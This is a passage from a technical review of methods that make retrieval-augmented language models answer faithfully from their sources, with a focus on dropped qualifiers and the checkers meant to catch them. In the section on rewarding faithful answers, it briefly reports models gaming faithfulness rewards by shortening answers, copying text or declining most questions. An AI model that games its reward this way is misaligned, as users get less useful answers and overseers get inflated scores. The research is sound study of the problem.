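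Nguyen and colleagues also report that a hallucination score for Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 21.2 to 14.9. The score comes from SelfCheckGPT, which measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt disagree, so a model that dropped "second-" every time could still score well. Nguyen and colleagues' method tags facts in the question, not in retrieved passages, so its benefit for RAG remains uncertain. Its highlights helped people check correct answers faster but made them more likely to accept wrong ones.

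Another option is to have the model quote the relevant sentences before it answers. This would put a qualifier such as "second-" near where the model needs it. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, which compares sentences that models mostly copied from their sources with sentences they mostly wrote themselves. In the RAGTruth answers, human annotators labelled 1.9% of the copied sentences as unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the others. This does not show that asking for quotations would cause the same improvement, since models may copy more when a question is easy.

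Copied sentences can also lose qualifiers. Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half its words belong to exact matches of five words or more. Suppose the source reads "Founded in 1821, Hartwell is the second-oldest college in the state", and the answer drops "second-". The first six of the answer's eleven words match the source exactly, so the sentence still counts as copied. Quoting the sentence exactly would keep "second-", but would miss a limit stated in another sentence. A prompt should therefore ask for the supporting sentence together with any text that limits it. An instruction to preserve the source's level of certainty may also help, although many hedges still changed when Belem and colleagues tested this.

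### Turning down memory inside the model

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, intervene in the feed-forward networks, which seem to store much of a model's memory. They compared these networks' activity in faithful and unfaithful answers from Llama 3 8B, then switched off the eight layers where activity rose most in unfaithful ones. Next, they trained the model to answer from the passages, with a penalty of

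max(0, γ − log P(answer | q, D) + log P(answer | q))

The penalty is zero once the passages raise the log probability of the correct answer by at least γ. Like context-aware decoding, this method compares the model's predictions with and without the passages, but it changes the model permanently.

The test used questions, drawn from six collections, on which the model's usual answer from memory conflicted with an accurate passage. On average, the share of answers that matched the passage rose from 63.4% to 69.5%, and the share that matched the wrong memory fell from 10.9% to 6.2%. Training without switching off any layers produced almost the same share of answers matching the passage (69.5%), but 7.0% still matched memory. When eight random layers were switched off instead of the selected ones, 67.7% of answers matched the passage and 7.2% matched memory, so choosing the right layers helped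 only modestly. Switching off ten or more layers sharply reduced the model's use of the passages, so these networks evidently do more than store facts that compete with the source.

Latent probing tries to find conflicts before the model answers. *ProbeRAG*, the method in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), splits the passages into single statements and keeps those that best match the question. A small classifier, or probe, then reads the model's internal representation of each statement and predicts whether it conflicts with memory. The system marks the conflicting statements, and a further round of training teaches the model to give them more attention:

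loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary training loss + λ × average of (1 − attention to marked words)

The study compared several methods on Llama 3.1 8B. ConFiQA contains passages with deliberately false facts, and the SQuAD questions also involve conflicts with memory. Exact matches were:

| Method | ConFiQA, one fact needed | ConFiQA, several conflicts | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reader | 49.0% | 22.5% | 46.0% |
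| Context-aware decoding | 38.1% | 11.4% | 41.8% |
| ParamMute | 73.2% | 60.9% | 48.5% |
| CANOE (reinforcement learning) | 77.7% | 74.2% | 49.7% |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7% | 87.7% | 53.3% |

The trained methods all used ConFiQA's training questions, which probably explains why their advantage was much larger on ConFiQA than on SQuAD. Context-aware decoding did worse than the ordinary reader on all three, so its early success does not extend to every model and task.

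As λ rose in ProbeRAG, attention to the marked statements kept increasing before levelling off, but accuracy peaked at a λ of 0.1 to 0.3 and then fell. Too much attention to one part of the text may have made the model neglect the rest, as the concentration hypothesis predicts. However, a higher λ also reduces the weight on ordinary training, which could lower accuracy by itself.

How much the method helps with a qualifier should depend on where the source states it. If the model's memory has Hartwell as the oldest college, the probe should flag "Hartwell is the second-oldest college" and direct attention to it. The probe would probably not flag "This ranking covers only public colleges", because it contradicts nothing in the model's memory. The system might already have discarded that sentence as a poor match for the question.

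### Rewarding faithful answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The results depend heavily on what the reward measures.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, call their method CANOE. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o turn them into 10,000 questions with passages. Some questions required several steps, some mixed unrelated passages, and others used passages with false facts so that memory would not help. For each question, the model writes a long answer and then a short one. It can earn one point for each of three things:

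- The short answer matches the expected one.
- The model gives the expected short answer again when the long answer replaces the passages.
- The output has the required format.

Llama 3 8B's average score on 11 tasks rose from 47.7 to 70.3, above GPT-4o's 58.8. Long answers also improved, but by less. On one set of questions, the share of answers in which MiniCheck, an automatic checker, found no unsupported statement rose from 58.5% to 64.9%. But the training reward has little to do with qualifiers. If the expected short answer is "Hartwell", a long answer that calls Hartwell the state's oldest college earns the full reward, even if the passages say only that it is the oldest public college.

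Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, reward a model for relying on its passages. Their method removes each supporting passage in turn and finds the one whose removal most reduces the log probability of the answer. If that drop exceeds a threshold, the reward for an answer of T tokens is

reward = largest drop ÷ √T

This reward may encourage answers that rely on a single passage. Suppose a nine-token answer states only that Hartwell is the oldest college, and removing the passage with that claim causes a drop of 6. The reward is 6 ÷ √9 = 2. Specifying that Hartwell is the oldest only among public colleges lengthens the answer to 16 tokens and makes it depend on a second passage, whose removal causes a drop of 4. The largest drop is still 6, so the reward falls to 6 ÷ √16 = 1.5.

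Averaging the drops over both supporting passages would reverse this preference. The answer without the limit would score (6 + 0) ÷ 2 ÷ 3 = 1, and the one with it (6 + 4) ÷ 2 ÷ 4 = 1.25. Tan and colleagues tried averaging and found almost no loss of accuracy (82.3% compared with 82.7% on their main set of tests), so it may be a practical way to protect qualifiers. It would work only if the training data labelled the passage containing the limit as supporting evidence.

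The version they recommend multiplies the reward by a score for correctness. Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode scored 89.4% on a test of faithfulness when trained this way, compared with 86.7% when training rewarded only correct answers. It also improved slightly on questions that require several passages, so there is no sign that the reward made the model use only one. These tests measured accuracy and would not have shown whether answers dropped qualifiers.

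A more direct reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported. Pham and colleagues found that a model can raise this share without becoming better at writing from its sources. When they trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward, the share of supported sentences on one test rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14 and copied much more text. The share of answers containing the expected facts fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. When they penalised copying, the model declined 64.5% of questions. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a similar problem in reasoning, where a model learned to write faithful sentences that added no information.

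To fix this, Pham and colleagues score each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it instead of copying it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. If the checker's probability of support is p, the credit is

credit = max(0, 1 − ln p ÷ ln 0.5)

This could help preserve hedges. Suppose the checker gives 0.95 to "the drug may reduce swelling" and 0.60 to "the drug reduces swelling". Both pass a threshold of 0.5, so a yes-or-no reward would be the same for both. This formula gives rewards of 0.93 and 0.26, respectively.

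Across four models and five sets of questions, the method reduced the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves by a median of 38% and produced 46% more supported sentences. Human annotators found a smaller improvement on one set, where unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. This is the most promising of these training methods for preserving qualifiers because it checks full sentences against the passages, but it still depends on the checker detecting that a word like "may" has been dropped.

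Two other methods change how answers are scored for reward. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), for medical questions, requires every claim to meet a minimum level of support, since an average can hide one unfaithful claim among many faithful ones. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on a model trained to detect hallucinations. The rate of hallucinated answers on one test fell from 3.29% to 1.02%, but the same model scored the results, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that model scores well.

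### When the passages are wrong

All these methods encourage the model to follow its passages. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, object that no fixed rule for choosing between memory and passages works in every setting. They give an answer 1 point if it is true, −1 if it is false and 0 if the model declines. If passages are right with probability π, the expected score of a fixed rule is

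S(π) = π × S(right passages) + (1 − π) × S(wrong passages)

Suppose a rule that makes the model follow the passages scores an average of 0.7 points when they are right and −0.6 when they are wrong. Its expected score is 0.57 if 90% of passages are right, but only 0.05 if half are. A rule that favors the model's memory may score higher than this one when half the passages are right and lower when 90% are.

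Pham and Tran tested this by asking the same questions with correct, missing, wrong or competing facts from Wikidata. In 267 cases, Llama 3.1 8B knew the right answer but received a wrong fact. It answered wrongly in 19.9% of these cases with ordinary decoding, 47.9% with context-aware decoding and 69.7% with AdaCAD, a variant that corrects more strongly when the predictions with and without passages differ more. AdaCAD was also the most accurate method when the facts were correct. The size of the difference between the predictions doesn't show whether the passage or the model's own knowledge is right.

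They instead estimate how reliable each source is. The model first writes notes from memory in six separate runs, and a small network estimates how likely each note is to be true. Another model call drafts an answer that keeps both sources visible. The system then combines this evidence with π, which the operator sets, and answers only if one candidate has a probability above one half.

Suppose that either the retrieved passages or the model's memory is right, but not both, and that in similar conflicts the passages have been right nine times as often as memory. If the evidence for this question favours memory by 4 to 1, the odds are still 9 to 4 for the passages, which gives them about a 69% chance of being right. If the two had been right equally often in similar conflicts, memory would have an 80% chance of being right.

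This system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 29.4 for the best alternative. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 35.0 compared with 27.5. It gave no advantage when the model lacked the relevant knowledge. The system needs a reasonable estimate of π, which may be hard to get for a new collection of documents.

The objection is a good one if the goal is a true answer. Faithfulness still makes sense as a separate measure, because an answer can report what the passages say and note that the model's own knowledge disagrees. Relying on memory is also risky for qualifiers. A model that wrongly remembers Hartwell as the oldest college might repeat this in all six runs, and the consistency of its notes would then count against an accurate passage.

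### Which tests would register a lost qualifier?

Like the methods that change the passages, most of these earned their best results on tests with short answers. The tests and rewards differ in whether they would detect a lost qualifier:

| Test | What it scores | Would it register a lost qualifier? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match, as in ConFiQA | Whether a short answer matches the expected one | Only if the qualifier changes that answer |
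| DRQA | Whether the answer gives the current value | Yes for an ignored date; a lost hedge counts only if it leads to the wrong value |
| Maths with added conditions | Whether the final answer is correct | Yes if the condition changes the answer, but the condition is in the question |
| SelfCheckGPT | Whether repeated answers agree | Only if some answers keep the qualifier and others lose it |
| CANOE's reward for long answers | Whether the long answer leads to the expected short one | Usually not |
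| Support for each sentence | Whether the passages support what the model wrote | Yes, if the checker notices the difference |

Researchers could adapt the exact-match tests by writing questions whose answers depend on the qualifier. For example, if a passage calls Hartwell the second-oldest college in the state, the answer to "Is Hartwell the oldest college in the state?" is "no". A model might answer this correctly but still drop "second-" when writing about the college, so each fact would also need a question that calls for a full sentence.

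## Can automatic checks find and repair a lost qualifier?

A faithfulness score reflects the loss of a qualifier only if the checker detects it. Current checkers find many unfaithful answers, but studies of them usually do not count lost qualifiers separately, and the way these tools work suggests that they miss some. Some compare the finished answer with the retrieved passages, while others measure activity inside the model as it writes. Repairing an answer can also remove a qualifier that the original answer had kept.

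### Checking an answer claim by claim

RT4CHART, the tool that Yu and colleagues built, checks an answer in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, one sentence at a time, without seeing the passages.
2. The tool cuts the passages into pieces of 25 sentences, each sharing 10 sentences with the next. The model compares every claim with every piece and returns "entailed", "contradicted" or "unsupported".
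3. A fixed rule combines the verdicts on each claim. If any piece contradicts the claim, the combined verdict is "contradicted". Otherwise, a single piece that entails the claim makes it "entailed". If no piece does either, it is "unsupported".
4. The model rechecks each claim against the full text and gives a final verdict. If a piece entailed or contradicted the claim, the prompt points to that piece as a hint.

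The answer passes only if the final verdict on every claim is "entailed".

In the earlier two-passage example, A calls Hartwell its state's oldest college and B calls it the country's second-oldest. Suppose the answer calls it the country's oldest. The piece containing A neither supports nor contradicts that claim, but the piece containing B contradicts it, so the combined verdict is "contradicted". The recheck should confirm this. Even if the model misread A as supporting the claim, the combined verdict would be the same, because a contradiction takes priority over support.

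The rule protects less when the source sentence is "the drug works in mice" and the answer's claim is "the drug works". The source does not contradict the shorter claim, so the correct verdict is "unsupported" for every piece. One lenient verdict of "entailed" would then change the combined result.

With these settings, about two-thirds of the sentences in a long text appear in two pieces. Suppose the model misjudges each comparison with a probability of 0.2, and its errors are independent. If two pieces contain "second-oldest", the combined verdict misses the contradiction only when both comparisons fail, which has a probability of 0.2², or 0.04. If two pieces contain "in mice", the combined verdict is wrong when either comparison fails:

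1 − (1 − 0.2)² = 0.36

The real gap is probably smaller, because a model that misreads a sentence once is likely to misread it again. The recheck can also correct either error.

When the limit is in a distant sentence, detecting its omission depends on the recheck. In the guidebook example, one piece entails that Hartwell is the state's oldest college. The piece explaining that the rankings cover only public colleges does not mention Hartwell, so by itself it neither supports nor contradicts the claim. The combined verdict is therefore "entailed", and only the recheck compares the claim with both sentences at once.

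Yu and colleagues found that the recheck raised the share of unfaithful answers the tool detected from 65.5% to 71.8% in one collection and from 88.1% to 92.0% in another, with slightly more false alarms. They did not report how many of the extra errors it found involved a limit in a separate sentence.

They also compared RT4CHART with four other detectors. The two that came closest to it were LettuceDetect, a trained model that marks unfaithful words in an answer, and Vectara's commercial detector, which gives the whole answer a single score. A score below 0.5 counts as unfaithful. In the results below, precision is the share of flagged answers that really were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful answers that the detector flagged. F1 combines them:

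F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Collection | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAGTruth++ (408 answers) | RT4CHART | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| | LettuceDetect | 0.921 | 0.233 | 0.371 |
| | Vectara | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.424 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance (2,675 answers) | RT4CHART | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |
| | LettuceDetect | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.681 |
| | Vectara | 0.894 | 0.608 | 0.724 |

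LettuceDetect and Vectara's detector rarely raised false alarms, but they missed about three-quarters of the unfaithful answers in RAGTruth++. LettuceDetect marked nothing in the answer that turned the "easiest" place to enter Syria into a "common route".

The RT4CHART team made RAGTruth-Enhance by rechecking RAGTruth answers that a language model had selected for review. Since RT4CHART also relies on a language model, RT4CHART and the recheck may have missed the same errors. Another group labeled RAGTruth++, so RT4CHART's lead on that dataset is better evidence.

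RT4CHART used the small model GPT-4o mini and cost about one cent per answer. With GLM-4.7 instead, it found over 98% of the unfaithful answers in both collections, but its precision on RAGTruth-Enhance fell to 0.663, so about a third of its warnings there were false.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can miss changes in certainty. It may treat a hedged statement in the source and a firmer one in the answer as equivalent because both cover the same topic. They do not report how often this happens.

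### When splitting changes the claim

The splitting step can itself lose a qualifier. Yu and colleagues tell the splitting model to preserve words such as "may", but they do not measure how often it does so. Splitting involves rewriting, and Belem and colleagues found that models often change the certainty of sentences they paraphrase.

A qualifier lost when an answer is split into claims can cause a false alarm. Suppose an answer correctly reads, "Hartwell is the oldest college in the state. This counts only public colleges." RT4CHART splits each sentence separately, so the first claim may lose its restriction to public colleges and then conflict with a passage about an older private college. In a version that processed the whole answer before splitting it, precision on question answering rose from 0.735 to 0.755, while recall fell from 0.892 to 0.830. Fewer false alarms of this kind could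 explain the higher precision, but the study did not test this.

Splitting can also hide a real error. Suppose a drug reduced swelling in mice and pain in patients, and the answer claims that it "reduced swelling in patients". Splitting this too finely produces two claims, "the drug reduced swelling" and "researchers tested the drug in patients". The source supports the second, and a lenient checker would accept the first. The error is in the link between swelling and patients, which neither claim contains.

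Some evaluations also define errors in a way that might not cover a lost qualifier. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical RAG system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, counts contradictions and unsupported additions as unfaithful, but not omissions. A grader could reasonably read "the drug works" as an unsupported claim about patients, which would be an error under this rule, or as an incomplete account of the mouse study, which would not.

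### Why shared words can mislead a checker

A claim that has lost its qualifier usually looks almost identical to its source, so a checker that treats shared words as a sign of entailment can miss the error. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced HANS, a test of whether entailment models rely on shared words in this way. One of its sentence pairs is "the doctor was paid by the actor" and "the doctor paid the actor". The words are nearly the same, but the second sentence reverses who paid whom. BERT, a leading language model at the time, did well on standard entailment tests but wrongly labelled most pairs of this kind as entailment.

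In other HANS pairs, the shorter sentence is an unbroken run of words from the longer one. For example, "the doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced" but does not entail it. "The drug works" is contained in "the drug works in mice" in the same way. In the standard training data of the time, when two sentences overlapped this much, one usually did entail the other, so models could learn to treat overlap as entailment and still score well.

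HANS does not test ordinals such as "second-" or hedges such as "may", and models have improved a lot since 2019. But more recent medical tests suggest that judging entailment is still difficult in related cases. *Faithful by Design* (2026) found that unsupported claims were the most common error in clinical trial summaries and the one that entailment scores detected worst. A claim such as "the drug works" can pass because a score can show that it does not conflict with its source without showing that the source supports it.

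*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tested whether models could tell when clinical results supported a causal claim. In one case, 8 of 20 wounds had healed over by day 14, but there was no comparison group. Average accuracy across the test cases was 49%, although all but one of the models scored above 95% on questions about the knowledge needed to judge such claims. The models evidently knew that a result without a comparison group is weak evidence, but did not reliably apply that knowledge.

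These tests do not isolate negation, ordinals or hedges. A direct test could pair each harmful deletion with a harmless one, such as shortening "red-brick college" to "college". A checker that relies on shared words would accept both deletions, and one that looks only for missing words would reject both.

### A checker trained to explain its verdicts

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give a yes-or-no verdict on a claim and explain it. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the explanations used in training. The researchers discarded an example if its verdict was wrong, if its explanation did not make the right verdict more likely, or if it did not help with a varied set of other cases. This filtering cut the training data from 52,000 examples to 28,000. Without it, the final score fell from 86.4 to 81.2.

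Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correct verdicts and for explanations that helped an untrained model reach the correct verdict. Across 12 tests, FaithLens scored 86.4 out of 100, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for MiniCheck, an earlier trained checker. The score averages the F1 for faithful claims and the F1 for unfaithful ones. On RAGTruth alone, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 and FaithLens 86.8. Checking 1,200 samples cost about 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

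Si and colleagues argue that checkers based on entailment models struggle with fine-grained errors, but their scores for FaithLens do not show how it handles a lost qualifier. They count a claim as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. Readers might disagree about whether "the drug works" passes that test when the document reports only a study in mice. FaithLens's explanations could help a person notice the lost qualifier. For example, if it approved the claim because "the document reports that the drug worked", the person could see that it had missed the limitation to mice.

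The researchers also found that splitting claims into smaller ones changed the average scores of ten checkers by no more than 0.5 points. Splitting may therefore be unnecessary for a good checker, although gains on some claims could have offset losses on others.

### Signals inside the model

A checker can also look for signs of error while the model writes. One common signal is entropy, the measure of spread that BEE-RAG applies to attention weights, here calculated from the probabilities of the possible next words. If the model gives "second" a probability of 0.7 and "oldest" 0.3, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If it gives "oldest" 0.98 and "second" 0.02, the entropy is only 0.14 bits, which makes the answer look more reliable even though the qualifier is almost certain to disappear. Entropy therefore can't reveal a confident mistake, and it could also be low throughout if the model confidently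 copies the guidebook's claim about Hartwell and omits the limit on another page.

*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem, that correctly copied answers can have high entropy. The paper studied induction heads, attention heads that continue patterns from earlier text. For example, after the model writes "Hartwell is the", an induction head can find the same words in a passage and make the word that followed them more likely.

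When the researchers replaced the output of five induction heads with its average, correct answers became less likely and entropy rose. These heads therefore increase the model's confidence overall. But they also appear to activate "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which spread the probabilities more evenly. Disabling those neurons lowered entropy. Because the two effects work against each other, a check based on entropy can wrongly flag a faithful answer.

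INTRYGUE corrects for this by multiplying entropy by a factor that is smaller when the induction heads are more active, so the same entropy gives a lower suspicion score. For answers to RAGTruth questions by Llama 2 7B, the method had a 72% chance of ranking a random unfaithful answer as more suspicious than a random faithful one, compared with 65% for the highest entropy in the answer alone. For Llama 2 13B, the figures were 73% and 62%. On summaries, INTRYGUE scored only 60% for both models, where 50% is chance.

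This correction could make some lost qualifiers harder to find. If the model copies "Hartwell is the oldest college in the state" word for word but omits a qualifier that appears elsewhere, its induction heads should be active, and INTRYGUE would lower the suspicion score for a misleading answer. INTRYGUE should work better when the model fails to copy something, such as the "second-" in "second-oldest".

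RAGLens looks for more specific signals. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, start with the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. A sparse autoencoder, a separate small network, converts it into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often link a feature to a recognisable concept. RAGLens records the highest activation of each feature across the answer, keeps the features that give the most information about faithfulness, and adds up their effects:

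log [P ÷ (1 − P)] = b + Σ_j f_j(z_j)

Here P is the estimated probability that the answer is unfaithful, z_j is the highest activation of feature j, and f_j is a learned curve. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B activates on unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" when the source gives no age. Another activates on words that the source supports, and its activation lowers P.

RAGLens scored 84% for Llama 2 7B's answers in RAGTruth and 90% for Llama 2 13B's, on the same measure as INTRYGUE. ReDeEP, an earlier method based on internal signals, scored 75% and 82%. However, RAGLens learned from labelled answers, and its signals did not always transfer to other tasks. With Llama 2 7B, a detector trained on summaries scored 83% on question answering, but one trained on descriptions of structured data scored only 54% on summaries.

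RAGLens can check an added detail, such as an age, at the word that states it, but a missing "may" leaves no word to check. RAGLens would have to detect the loss from the remaining words, such as "reduces". This is possible because the model's representation of each word also depends on the retrieved passages. The training labels would still have to mark such losses as errors, and the original RAGTruth labels missed many small errors.

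### Why a correct citation is not enough

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim, even if the model didn't use that document to write the claim. The model may have answered from memory and then looked for a document that seemed to match.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) tested this with Command-R+, a model built for RAG. They took short phrases that the model had supported with citations and added them to the end of other documents. For the question of who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they added "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When asked again, the model cited that text as a source for the actor's name.

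| Document that received the phrase | Model cited it for the phrase |
| --- | --- |
| Unrelated to the question | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 55% |

These rates cover only cases where the model repeated the phrase in its new answer. The 57% is a share of the documents planted in one condition, so it is not the share of all cited documents that the model hadn't used. It may also overstate the problem, because there is some reason to cite an article about *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers". The 12% is stronger evidence that the model sometimes cites a document merely because it contains the right words.

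The researchers checked whether the planted documents could have produced the answers. With only the planted document, the model gave the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it had documents it had originally cited. Most planted documents therefore did not seem to contain enough information for the claim.

Citations like these do little to protect a qualifier. Half of the cited phrases were about four tokens or shorter, and Wallat and colleagues note that such short phrases often omit part of the underlying claim. For example, a model might attach a citation only to "oldest college", which could look supported by a passage about the "second-oldest college" because the passage contains those words.

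van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined how Llama 3.1 8B decides to add a citation. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the two runs. Swapping the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question was the same both times. The model had apparently marked the name as one that also appeared in the document. Activity at the answer itself was not among the most decisive factors.

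If the model cites passages mainly because they share names with the question, it will probably cite the guidebook passage that mentions Hartwell rather than the one that limits the rankings to public colleges. This is an extrapolation from simple questions with one document each.

*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) describes medical answers that present clinical evidence about one drug as evidence about another. Every citation is real, and every finding comes from a retrieved document. Such answers can pass automatic hallucination checks and get nearly perfect faithfulness scores, because those checks do not confirm that the evidence is about the right drug.

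Suppose a user asks about drug X, and the answer reads "a trial found that it reduced swelling", citing a trial of drug Y. A checker that compares this sentence with the trial report may take "it" to mean Y and approve the claim. If the splitting step replaces "it" with "drug X", a strict comparison should find the claim unsupported. A drug's name limits a finding much as "in mice" does, so a checker should include the drug's name in every claim. *Position*, a paper on medical RAG, argues more generally that an answer can mislead by taking accurate information out of context.

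### Repairing the answer

Once a checker flags a claim, the system can delete it, replace it with text from the source or rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, August 2026) compared all three. A trained detector flagged 916 of 2,700 RAGTruth answers, and a simple program split them into 7,926 claims. The model Qwen 2.5 32B then estimated how likely the source was to support each claim, and claims that scored below 0.5 were sent for repair.

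For substitution, the system replaced the claim with the part of the source that shared the most words with it. For rewriting, a smaller model revised the claim. The system rejected replacements that added new names, numbers or dates, and Qwen checked the edited text again. If a rewrite failed, the system tried substitution, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim.

In one case, the answer contained the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source did not support the arrest date. Deletion removed the whole claim, while substitution and rewriting both kept the possible prison sentence and the word "could".

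Three models judged the answers before and after repair. The table gives the fall in the share of answers that each one judged unfaithful, in percentage points:

| | Deletion | Source substitution | Rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text retained | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
| Fall according to Qwen 2.5 32B | 39.2 | 31.7 | 28.4 |
| Fall according to Llama 3.1 70B | 26.1 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| Fall according to Gemma 2 27B | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

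All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, but the measured gain from rewriting ranged from 1.5 to 28.4 points. Gemma judged 99% of the original answers unfaithful and 98% of the rewritten ones, so it could hardly register an improvement. The gains were largest when judged by Qwen, which had also chosen the claims to repair and checked the edits. Qwen's scores probably overstate the gains, because an edit that passed its check during repair is likely to pass again. The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages, but it does not show which method is best for readers, because deleting more text leaves fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers did not measure whether the repaired answers were useful.

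The system also edited 83.5% of the answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean. Only 40% of the claims that Qwen flagged overlapped with a marked error. Some of the other flags may have been right, because the original annotators missed many errors, but the experiment could not distinguish edits that fixed missed errors from harmful ones.

Xiong and colleagues had Llama 2 7B revise its own answers after a warning from RAGLens. When the warning also marked the suspicious words, human annotators, who checked only 45 answers, judged 32 of the originals unfaithful (71.1%) and 25 of the revisions (55.6%). GPT-4o, which judged 450 answers, found a drop from 37.8% to 34.2%.

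Neither experiment measured how many qualifiers the repairs restored. Substituting the closest source sentence should work well when that sentence contains both the claim and its qualifier. For example, "the drug works" would become "the drug works in mice". Rewriting the claim could also restore the qualifier, but a rewrite that drops a "may" adds no name, number or date, so only the checking model could catch the loss.

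Replacing a claim with the closest source sentence may fail when the qualifier is elsewhere in the source. For the claim that Hartwell is the state's oldest college, the closest sentence is the same claim without the limit to public colleges, so the replacement wouldn't restore that limit. A better method would search for both the supporting sentence and any text that restricts it, then check the whole edited answer.

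Deletion can create the error it is meant to fix. Suppose an answer correctly calls Hartwell the oldest college and then adds that the ranking covers only public colleges. If the checker wrongly flags the second statement, deleting it leaves the claim about Hartwell without its qualifier.
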